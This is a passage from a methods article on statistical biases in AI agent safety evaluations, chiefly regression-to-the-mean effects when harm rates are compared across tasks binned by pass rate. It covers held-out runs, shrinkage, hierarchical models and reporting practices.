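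For each pair with enough runs, Zhang and Long randomly held out one run with skills and one without. They used the remaining runs to pick the pairs in which the agent scored at least 0.8 without skills, and repeated this over 2,000 random splits. In the runs used for picking, skills appeared to lower success by 16.1 percentage points. In the held-out runs, the loss was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1. An agent that passed every run without skills can't do better with them, so chance can only make skills look harmful. The held-out run without skills wasn't used for picking, so the agent is no more likely to be lucky in it than in any other run.

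Some of the losses were real. When Zhang and Long instead picked pairs in which skills had lowered success, the average loss was 56.2 points in the runs used for picking and still 9.9 points in the held-out runs.

Timeouts are the closest thing in these data to harm, because a timeout is a separate event that tends to go with failure. Where they were recorded, timeouts were 1.26 times as common with skills as without. Among the pairs picked because skills had lowered success, the ratio was 2.3. The same runs were used to pick those pairs and to count their timeouts.

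Zhang and Long then tested rules for deciding when an agent should load its skills. Under the simplest rule, the agent loads them only if it scores below 0.8 without them. Two others use a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict the effect of skills from 17 features, including the score without skills. The table shows the difference in success rate between each rule and always loading skills, in percentage points.

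| Rule | Same runs | Shuffled labels | Held-out runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load if score without skills is below 0.8 | +2.9 | +4.5 | +0.1 (−0.7 to +0.9) |
| Random forest, seeking the largest gain | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 (−0.9 to +0.9) |
| Random forest, avoiding losses | +2.1 | +5.7 | −0.3 (−1.3 to +0.7) |
| Use whichever condition scored higher | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.6 (−3.0 to −0.2) |

The "same runs" column uses the recorded runs both to guide the decision and to score it. For the next column, Zhang and Long repeated the analysis after randomly shuffling the labels "with skills" and "without skills" among the runs of each pair, which removes any effect of skills. The rules gained even more with shuffled labels, so their gain of 2 to 3 points in the original analysis is not evidence that they work. On held-out runs, none of the rules significantly improved results, and picking the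 higher-scoring condition made them significantly worse.

In the paper's worked example, the false gain comes from luck. Suppose an agent has p = 0.7 with or without skills. It passes all three runs without skills 0.7³ = 34% of the time. The simplest rule then skips the skills and records a score of 1.0, although the agent would average 0.7 in fresh runs. This adds about 0.34 × 0.3, or 10 percentage points, to the score. The gains were probably larger on shuffled labels because skipping skills loses nothing there, whereas in the real data skills usually help.

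### Keeping a run's luck out of its own bin

The simplest remedy is to assign bins using one set of runs and measure harm in another. For example, researchers can run each model 40 times on each task to assign the task's bin, then count harm only in 10 separate runs. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains that ordinary confidence intervals remain valid after such a split, even if researchers freely explore the data used for selection. In the budget for 2 models and 200 tasks, the 4,000 harm runs cost about $19,500 at the average price of Fable 5.2 at high effort and Haiku 5.5.

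The review also points out that splitting wastes information, in this case the harm that occurs in the solve runs. Because runs of the same task are correlated, the loss is smaller than the number of unused runs suggests. At the earlier correlation of 0.212, counting harm in 10 runs of a task gives as much information as 3.4 independent runs, and counting it in all 50 gives only as much as 4.4.

If possible, researchers should make all 50 runs in random order, then randomly choose 10 to measure harm and use the rest to set the bin, so that a model update halfway through affects both sets alike. This works only if the runs are independent. Khurdi checked this by replaying runs and found that only the timestamps varied. If one outage can spoil several runs of a task, it is safer to assign whole sessions to one set or the other, so that the same outage doesn't affect both.

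With twin tasks, separate runs set the bin and measure the harm. But a measure of how often the agent still passes a task once the hazard is added, given that it passed the twin, includes some tasks whose twin it passed by luck. Such luck doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in *OSGuard* (2026), which built its hazardous tasks from ones the agent had completed without the hazard. The agent reached the goal again in every unguarded run, and did so safely in 62.2% of them.

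Researchers can avoid dedicated harm runs by splitting each task's runs into halves A and B. They bin the task by its solve rate in A and count harm in B, then bin it by B and count harm in A, and average the two results for each bin. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proposes this kind of swap, known as cross-fitting, for a different kind of test, to offset the statistical power lost by splitting. However, only half the runs set each bin, so tasks are misplaced more often. With ten runs in all, a task with p = 0.1 goes into the wrong bin 41% of the time, compared with 26% if all ten runs set the bin. The two results for a task also aren't independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks.

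Leaving out the scored run is more economical. Researchers bin each run by the pass rate of the task's other runs, then count whether the run itself did harm. For a task with k successes in n runs, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a study of model training, gives the rate of the other runs as

- (k − 1)/(n − 1) if the scored run succeeded;
- k/(n − 1) if it failed.

With 3 successes in 5 runs, the successful runs go into the bin for 0.5 and the failed ones into the bin for 0.75. This puts a task's failures in an easier bin than its successes, but the effect balances out over all tasks. In the example with 320 identical tasks, the measured harm rate is 10% at every pass rate.

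Dropping tasks before binning the runs can upset this balance. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) explains that removing a high value from a fixed set lowers the average of the rest, so the removed value and that average are negatively correlated. Suppose researchers first drop every task with either no successes or five successes. If the other four runs of a remaining task all failed, the scored run must have succeeded. By the same logic, it must have failed if the other four all succeeded. Harm is then 0% at the hard end and 20% at the easy end, a false gradient in the opposite direction. Researchers should therefore keep all tasks until they have binned the runs.

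The next table shows the total number of runs each method needs for 2 models and 200 tasks if every bin assignment must be based on 40 runs.

| Method | Runs per task | Runs that measure harm | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same runs for both (biased) | 40 | 40 | 16,000 |
| Leave out the scored run | 41 | 41 | 16,400 |
| Separate solve and harm runs | 50 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Split and swap | 80 | 80 | 32,000 |

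Leaving out the scored run needs the fewest extra runs, but someone has to check all 41 runs for harm instead of 10. Like splitting and swapping, it also works only if the number of runs doesn't depend on the results. Under the two-stage plan, where only borderline tasks get 30 more runs, harm should be measured on new runs made after the sorting is finished. Separate runs are the safer choice for most studies.

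### What shuffling can reveal

Shuffling needs no new runs, only computing time. To apply it to harm, researchers pool all the runs of one model, keeping each run's success and harm results together, and assign them to tasks at random. They then bin the shuffled tasks, compute the harm rates from the same runs, and repeat the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. The shuffled tasks don't differ in difficulty, so any consistent gradient comes from reusing the runs. In the 320-task example, shuffling gives the same gradient from 20% to 0% as the original data, so the original gradient is no evidence that hard tasks lead to more harm.

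A match between the original and shuffled data isn't evidence against a real difference in harm rates. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.8, and the agent does harm in 20% of failed runs only. The true harm rates are 16% and 4%, but the original and shuffled data both show harm falling from 20% for tasks with no successes in five runs to 0% for tasks with five. Fresh runs reveal the difference, giving about 16% and 4% for these two groups instead of 10% for both. Shuffling can expose a false result, but it can't replace separate runs.

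### The mismatch between models remains

None of these procedures removes the mismatch between a strong and a weak model at the same pass rate, because which tasks enter the bin still depends partly on luck. In the Beta example, tasks with 3 successes in 5 runs have an average p of 0.636 for the strong model and 0.455 for the weak one. If both models do harm in 20% of failed runs and never in successful ones, fresh runs of these tasks give harm rates of 7.3% for the strong model and 10.9% for the weak one.

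Counting harm in the original five runs would give 8% for both models, since each failed twice. That comparison is fair here only because harm depends solely on whether the run fails. If failed runs also do more harm on harder tasks, the weak model looks more dangerous in the original runs too, even when the two models behave alike at every p.

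## Statistical corrections for noisy bins and when they fail

A statistical correction is meant to remove the mismatch between a strong and a weak model at the same pass rate, using a study's existing runs. This is possible because the binomial model predicts how noisy a pass rate is.

### Pulling each pass rate toward its own model's average

The simplest correction replaces each observed pass rate with the p that Kelley's formula predicts from it. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme rates toward the average. The formula needs two variances for each model, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimate them from n runs per task as

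within-task variance = average of [n/(n − 1)] × pass rate × (1 − pass rate),

between-task variance = variance of the pass rates − within-task variance / n.

If p follows a Beta distribution, the sum of its two parameters equals the within-task variance divided by the between-task variance. The first parameter is this sum times the model's average pass rate, and the second is the sum minus the first.

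In the earlier example, the strong model's values of p follow Beta(4, 2). With five runs per task, its pass rates average 0.667 and have a variance of about 0.0698, and the within-task variance is 0.1905. The between-task variance is then 0.0698 − 0.1905/5 = 0.0317. The Beta parameters sum to 0.1905/0.0317, or 6, so with a mean of 0.667 they must be 4 and 2. The same steps give 2 and 4 for the weak model.

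The corrected value for k successes in five runs is (4 + k)/11 for the strong model and (2 + k)/11 for the weak one. The table lists these values alongside the harm rates in fresh runs, assuming both models follow the harm curve 0.30 − 0.25p.

| Successes in 5 runs | Corrected p, strong | Harm, strong | Corrected p, weak | Harm, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.364 | 20.9% | 0.182 | 25.5% |
| 1 | 0.455 | 18.6% | 0.273 | 23.2% |
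| 2 | 0.545 | 16.4% | 0.364 | 20.9% |
| 3 | 0.636 | 14.1% | 0.455 | 18.6% |
| 4 | 0.727 | 11.8% | 0.545 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.818 | 9.5% | 0.636 | 14.1% |

At 3 successes in 5, the models still differ by 4.5 percentage points. But wherever their corrected values are equal, so are their harm rates. The strong model's tasks with 3 successes match the weak model's tasks with 5, and both have a harm rate of 14.1%. To use all the tasks at once, researchers can fit

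harm rate = a + b × corrected p + c × (1 for the strong model, 0 for the weak one),

where c is the difference between the models at equal difficulty. In this example c is zero. With raw pass rates in place of corrected ones, c is −4.5 points.

In the table, the two models' corrected values overlap only between 0.364 and 0.636. Outside that range, the comparison depends on assuming that the harm curve stays a straight line.

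The correction needs a separate average for each model. If researchers pool equal numbers of tasks from both models and fit one Beta distribution to all of them, its parameters are 1.6 and 1.6. Then 3 successes in 5 give a corrected value of 4.6/8.2 = 0.561 for either model, and the false gap remains 4.5 points. A fixed starting assumption has the same defect. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* gives each prompt an independent Beta distribution that uses no data from other prompts. If that distribution starts as Beta(1, 1) for every task, 3 successes in 5 become 4/7 for both models.

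With unequal numbers of runs, it is better to choose the parameters α and β that make the observed counts most probable. For one task, the probability of k successes in n runs is

P(k successes) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. This version also suits the two-stage plan, in which borderline tasks get extra runs. Early stopping biases the raw pass rates, but the corrected value (α + k)/(α + β + n) remains right on average if the Beta distribution is right, because the decision to stop depends only on results that k and n already include.

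Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested this correction on language models answering mathematics and science questions, with 80 recorded answers per question. From five answers per question, they estimated two measures of success over 60 answers, including the chance that all 60 are correct. Treating the raw rates as exact gave average errors of 13 to 15 points. Fitting a Beta distribution, or a mixture of several, reduced the errors to between 5 and 7 points on sets of 30 to 53 problems and to 1.4 points on a set of 3,600. A single Beta distribution was enough in 95% of the fits, but the selection rule penalizes extra components, and complex structure is hard to detect in small problem sets. Both measures describe whole benchmarks, so the results are weaker evidence that the correction is accurate for individual tasks.

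The correction is also less reliable with fewer tasks. In the Beta example with 200 tasks and five runs of each, the between-task variance of 0.032 has a standard error of about 0.007. An error of that size shifts the corrected p for a task with 3 successes in 5 by about 0.01, which changes the predicted harm rate by 0.3 points. With 20 tasks, the standard error is about 0.022, and the estimated variance can easily be zero or negative. The formula would then move every task's estimate to the average and erase the differences in difficulty.

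### Estimating the task distribution without choosing its shape

A Beta distribution can have one peak or concentrate near 0 and 1, but it can't describe tasks whose solve rates cluster around both 0.4 and 0.8. A more flexible method, which Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz analyzed in 1956, fits whatever distribution makes the observed counts most probable.

In practice, researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and estimate what share of the tasks has each value of p. They can start with equal shares and repeat two steps until the shares settle:

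1. For each task, calculate how probable each value of p is, given the task's successes and the current shares.
2. Average these probabilities over all tasks to get the new shares.

*Nonparametric Finite Mixture Models with Possible Shape Constraints* (2021) treats the grid version as a convex optimization problem, so the search can't get stuck in a misleading local optimum. The estimate consists of a few isolated values even when the true distribution is smooth, as *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) points out. A spike at 0.37 therefore doesn't mean that a distinct group of tasks has p = 0.37.

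The more serious problem is that a few runs per task give little information about the shape of the distribution of p. The psychologist Frederic Lord studied this problem for psychological tests in the 1960s, according to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019). *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data* (2025) explains that with n runs per task, the expected counts depend only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Any two distributions that share these n averages produce the same expected counts, however many tasks there are.

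For example, consider two task sets:

- Set A has half its tasks at p = 0.25 and half at p = 0.75.
- Set B has one eighth of its tasks at p = 0, three quarters at p = 0.5 and one eighth at p = 1.

With three runs per task, both sets give no successes on 21.9% of tasks, one on 28.1%, two on 28.1% and three on 21.9%, so researchers could not tell the sets apart from these results even with a million tasks. But every task in A belongs in the 0.2 to 0.8 bin, while a quarter of the tasks in B don't. The correction is also uncertain, because the expected p after two successes in three runs is 0.625 in A and 0.5 in B. The harm curve above gives harm rates of 14.4% and 17.5% at these values.

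A fourth run per task makes the sets distinguishable. Two successes in four runs occur on 21.1% of the tasks in A and 28.1% in B, and a study would need about 180 tasks for an 80% chance of telling A from B. Researchers can also use the fourth run to estimate the corrected value, the expected p, without assuming any distribution. Among tasks with two successes in the first three runs, the fourth run succeeds 62.5% of the time in A and 50% in B, and these rates are the expected p for those tasks.

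Borrowing the shape of the success-rate distribution from another study is risky. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question from four open language models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most success rates were close to 0 or 1. On three benchmarks that demand more reasoning, success rates were spread over the whole range, and the pattern also differed between models.

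### Fitting success and harm together

Letting each task count partly in several bins accounts for uncertainty about which bin it belongs in, but biases the estimated harm rates if harm depends on difficulty. Under this method, a task that is 22% likely to be hard counts with a weight of 0.22 toward the hard bin's harm rate and 0.78 toward the easy bin's.

In the earlier example with two kinds of task (p = 0.8 and p = 0.4), five solve runs per task and the correct weights give the following harm rates.

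| | True rate, both models | Strong, weighted | Weak, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 20% | 13.8% | 17.7% |
| Easy tasks | 5% | 6.6% | 10.2% |

The strong model again looks about four points safer in both bins. Its tasks with 3 successes in 5 have a harm rate of 8.3%, mostly because 78% of them are easy. Weighting makes these tasks count less toward the hard bin, but it still uses their overall 8.3% rate there instead of the rate for the hard tasks among them.

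The remedy is to treat each group's harm rate as a mixture:

harm rate = P(hard) × hard-task rate + P(easy) × easy-task rate.

Each number of successes gives one such equation, with known probabilities and the same two unknown rates. Solving the equations together gives 20% and 5% for both models.

A joint hierarchical model extends this to any value of p. It treats p as an unknown quantity for every task and describes both kinds of run at once:

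- the values of p for each model follow that model's own distribution, such as a Beta;
- the successes in the solve runs follow the binomial model with probability p;
- the harmful runs follow the binomial model with probability h, where log(h/(1 − h)) = a + b × p + u.

Each model has its own a, and the difference between the two a values measures how much more readily one model does harm at equal difficulty. The term u varies by task because some tasks elicit more harm than others with the same p. If b differs between the models, the gap between them depends on p.

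Software fits the model by drawing thousands of plausible sets of values for all the unknowns. To estimate the harm rate in a bin, researchers take one draw, select the tasks whose drawn p lies in the bin, and average their drawn values of h. They repeat this for every draw. The mean of these averages is the estimate, and their spread gives an interval. Unlike the weighted average, this method lets a task's harm rate change along with its assumed difficulty.

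In a joint model, harm results also affect the estimated difficulty. In the example, a task that the strong model solves in 3 of 5 runs has a 22% chance of being hard. If the strong model then does harm in 3 of 10 fresh runs, that chance rises to 84%, assuming that only difficulty makes harm more common. If some tasks are more tempting and the researchers leave out u, the fit will misclassify tempting tasks as hard. The harm runs must also be separate from the solve runs, or the joint model needs different harm rates for failed and successful runs.

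### Correction tables and deliberately added noise

A misclassification table shows how often tasks with each label truly belong in each bin. Suppose researchers label a task easy if at least 4 of 5 runs succeed, and hard otherwise. In the example with two kinds of task, this gives:

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hard, among tasks labeled hard | 46.5% | 89.0% |
| Truly hard, among tasks labeled easy | 2.9% | 21.6% |
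| Harm rate, labeled hard | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Harm rate, labeled easy | 5.4% | 8.2% |

For the strong model, the true harm rates are the solution of two equations:

12.0% = 0.465 × hard-task rate + 0.535 × easy-task rate

5.4% = 0.029 × hard-task rate + 0.971 × easy-task rate

The solution is harm rates of 20% and 5%, and the weak model's own table gives the same rates. Each model needs its own table because the share of truly hard tasks among those with a given label depends on how many of the model's tasks are hard. Applying the strong model's table to the weak model's results gives harm rates of 30.8% and 7.6%, which increases the false gap on hard tasks from 6.4 points without a correction to 10.8 points.

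Solving the equations also magnifies random error. For the strong model, a one-point error in the harm rate of tasks labeled hard becomes a 2.2-point error in the corrected rate. With small samples, the corrected rate can even be negative.

The method has a further weakness with real bins, because misplaced tasks aren't typical of the bin they belong in. When the strong model in the Beta example fails all five runs of a task, p has an 88% chance of being above 0.2. The model's true harm rates are 26.0% in the lowest bin and 15.1% in the middle one, so the table gives a predicted rate of 0.12 × 26.0% + 0.88 × 15.1% = 16.4% for these tasks. The actual rate is 20.9%, because most of these tasks come from the hard end of the middle bin. Correction tables therefore work best with narrow bins or distinct kinds of task.

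In SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation), researchers add noise on purpose, see how the result changes, and extrapolate back to no noise. The method needs neither a table nor a task distribution. With agent runs, they can add noise by discarding runs at random, since the noise variance is proportional to 1/n. In the Beta example, the false gap at equal pass rates is 1.1 points with 40 solve runs per task, 1.9 points with 20, and 3.1 points with 10. A smooth curve through these three results, plotted against 1/n and extended to 1/n = 0, gives a gap of 0.1 points.

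SIMEX is less useful when runs are scarce. A study with 10 runs per task could compare the results from 10, 5 and 2 runs, which give false gaps of 3.1, 4.5 and 6.3 points. The same extrapolation then leaves a false gap of 1.3 points.

### What the success rates of real agents look like

The main test of these statistical models on agents is in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The paper analyzed 11,650 runs by four AI models on 165 tasks from GAIA. On most tasks, the AI models passed every time or failed every time, so the success rates peaked at 0 and 1.

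They compared a binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which lets the success probability vary around the value predicted from the AI model, task and reasoning effort. The beta-binomial model was estimated to predict new data better. Both models included a term for each task's difficulty across all agents, so the result suggests that a shared difficulty ranking isn't enough, which agrees with the earlier evidence for measuring p separately for each agent. The comparison doesn't show that a Beta distribution is the best choice, since they didn't test other flexible distributions. Their beta-binomial model also uses a single variation parameter for all four agents, which would be a poor assumption when one agent is much more consistent than another.

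The correction is smaller when solve rates have two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in code generation without agents, where 79.7% of problems had five passes or five failures in five runs. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, which implies a reliability of about 0.94 with five runs, so the corrected values stay close to the observed ones. But the researchers warn that the Beta fit is sensitive to small changes in the data when both parameters are far below 1, as they are here.

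Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, found that repeated results varied more than the binomial model allows on both AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Adding a parameter for this excess variation improved the fit markedly and hardly changed the ranking of the agents, but it showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find known software vulnerabilities, also found a much better fit with such a parameter. The improvement was about seven times its standard error.

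Excess variation can have two causes, which a single success count per task can't distinguish. First, an agent may do better or worse on particular tasks than its overall ability and the tasks' overall difficulty predict. This is harmless if the study estimates p separately for each agent. Second, chance events such as a slow server may affect all runs of the same task. The binomial model is then wrong, and the corrections above are too weak because they treat this shared noise as real differences between tasks.

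Even slight dependence between runs weakens shrinkage. If runs of the same task in the Beta example have a correlation of 0.05 beyond what p explains, shrinkage removes only about 3.9 of the 4.9 points of the false gap. To detect dependence, researchers can spread each task's runs over several sessions and check whether results from the same session agree more than results from different sessions.

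Similar tasks cause a related problem, because most hierarchical models treat tasks as independent draws. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and Gray, grouped similar prompts when estimating how well language models resist adversarial attacks. This reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%. An agent study with 20 variants of one database task could also model them as a group.

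Hierarchical models seem to cope well with small samples. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, also from ICML, compared them with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning varied with the amount of data only a quarter as much as estimates from resampling whole groups of results. Stability alone doesn't establish accuracy, because a model that pulls every estimate strongly toward the average is also stable.

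### When a correction is worse than none

*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) examines two corrections that biologists use to study whether an animal's starting value affects how much it later changes. One such question is whether lizards that already tolerate heat well gain less tolerance when exposed to it. Noise in the first measurement creates a negative slope between starting value and change, even if there is no real relation.

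The first method, from Berry and colleagues in 1984, corrects the slope using the correlation between the two measurements, without separate information about the noise. It is unbiased only if the true slope is zero and individuals don't differ in how they respond. When the true slope is below −1, the correction increases the error. For a true slope of −1.5 in Fontanari and Santos's blood-pressure example, their formulas give an uncorrected slope of −1.35 and a corrected slope of 0.03. The method can introduce an error even when the measurements have no noise.

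The second method, Blomqvist's (1977), uses a known noise variance and is correct on average. But in simulations with 100 individuals, its estimates had about twice the variance of the uncorrected slope, so a single study's corrected estimate could easily be further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Below about 50 individuals, it sometimes gave very wrong results. In data on 111 blue tits, the estimated relation between the length of their telomeres (the caps on their chromosomes) and later shortening was 0.77 without correction, 0.52 with Blomqvist's method and −0.01 with Berry's.

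Agent studies can avoid the first failure because they can measure the noise by repeating runs. They also don't compute a change score, so the same error doesn't enter both sides of the comparison. The second failure still applies, because correcting the harm curve for noise means dividing its measured slope by the reliability, which also magnifies the slope's random error. With five solve runs and a reliability of 0.45, that error grows by a factor of 2.2.

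A rough calculation shows when the correction is worthwhile. It uses the Beta example with five solve runs and ten harm runs per task, and Khurdi's correlation of 0.212 between harm results on the same task. The table gives the typical error, combining bias and random error, in the estimated difference between the two models.

| Tasks per model | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 7.0 points |
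| 200 | 5.1 points | 3.5 points |

The correction starts to help at about 60 tasks per model. With 20 solve runs per task, it takes about 100 tasks, because there is less bias to remove. Tironi and colleagues saw a similar effect. For one of their measures over 60 answers, the raw rates became more accurate than the fitted distribution at about 40 answers per question.

For small studies, Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the result uncorrected and comparing it with what noise alone would produce. If two AI agents show a gap of 6 points at equal pass rates and the expected false gap is 4.5 points, the observed gap should be compared with 4.5 instead of zero. With a standard error of 2 points, the remaining 1.5 points are no evidence that the models behave differently. The expected false gap depends on the slope of the harm curve, which is hard to estimate from a small study, so researchers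 should calculate it for a range of plausible slopes.

### Testing the analysis on simulated data

Before applying a correction to real results, researchers can check it on simulated studies in which they know the answer. They draw values of p for each model, simulate the solve and harm runs, and pass the results through the whole analysis, including any two-stage plan and minimum bin sizes. Three kinds of simulation are useful:

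- Give both models the same harm curve. A test at the 5% level should report a difference in about 5% of the studies. With 1,000 simulated studies, this rate has a standard error of 0.7 points.
- Give one model a higher curve by a known amount. The estimates should center on that amount, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain it.
- Break the assumptions. Replace the Beta distribution with two clusters of tasks, let runs in one session share luck, or bend the harm curve, and see how large the errors become.

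Success in the first two only shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. The third shows how much depends on them.

The real data allow two more checks. Researchers can compare the number of tasks at each success count with the number the fitted distribution predicts. For 200 tasks from Beta(4, 2) with five runs each, about 5 tasks should have no successes and 44 should have five. If 25 tasks have none, the Beta distribution is wrong for this model. Researchers can also set aside some solve runs and compare the pass rates in those runs with the corrected values. The second check is better because it tests the numbers that the harm comparison uses. For a hierarchical model, they should also confirm that the fitting procedure has converged. Luettgau and colleagues run four independent chains of draws and check that they agree.

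### What to publish

According to Future Ethics, a report from the US standards agency NIST, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It also warns against confusing performance on a benchmark's own questions with performance on similar questions in general. For a comparison at equal difficulty, a useful disclosure includes:

- the number of solve runs, successes, harm runs and harmful runs for every task and model, with the session of each run, so that others can try a different correction;
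- the estimated task distribution and reliability for each model;
- the harm difference before and after correction, with intervals for both;
- the assumed shape of the harm curve, and the range of p in which both models have enough tasks;
- any starting assumptions in a Bayesian model, and how much the result changes under others;
- whether the intervals apply to these tasks only or to similar tasks as well;
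- the false-alarm rate in the simulations;
- which correction the researchers chose in advance, and every other one they tried.

The last item matters because the methods can disagree as widely as they did for the blue tits, and researchers who try several could report only the one that gives the result they expected.
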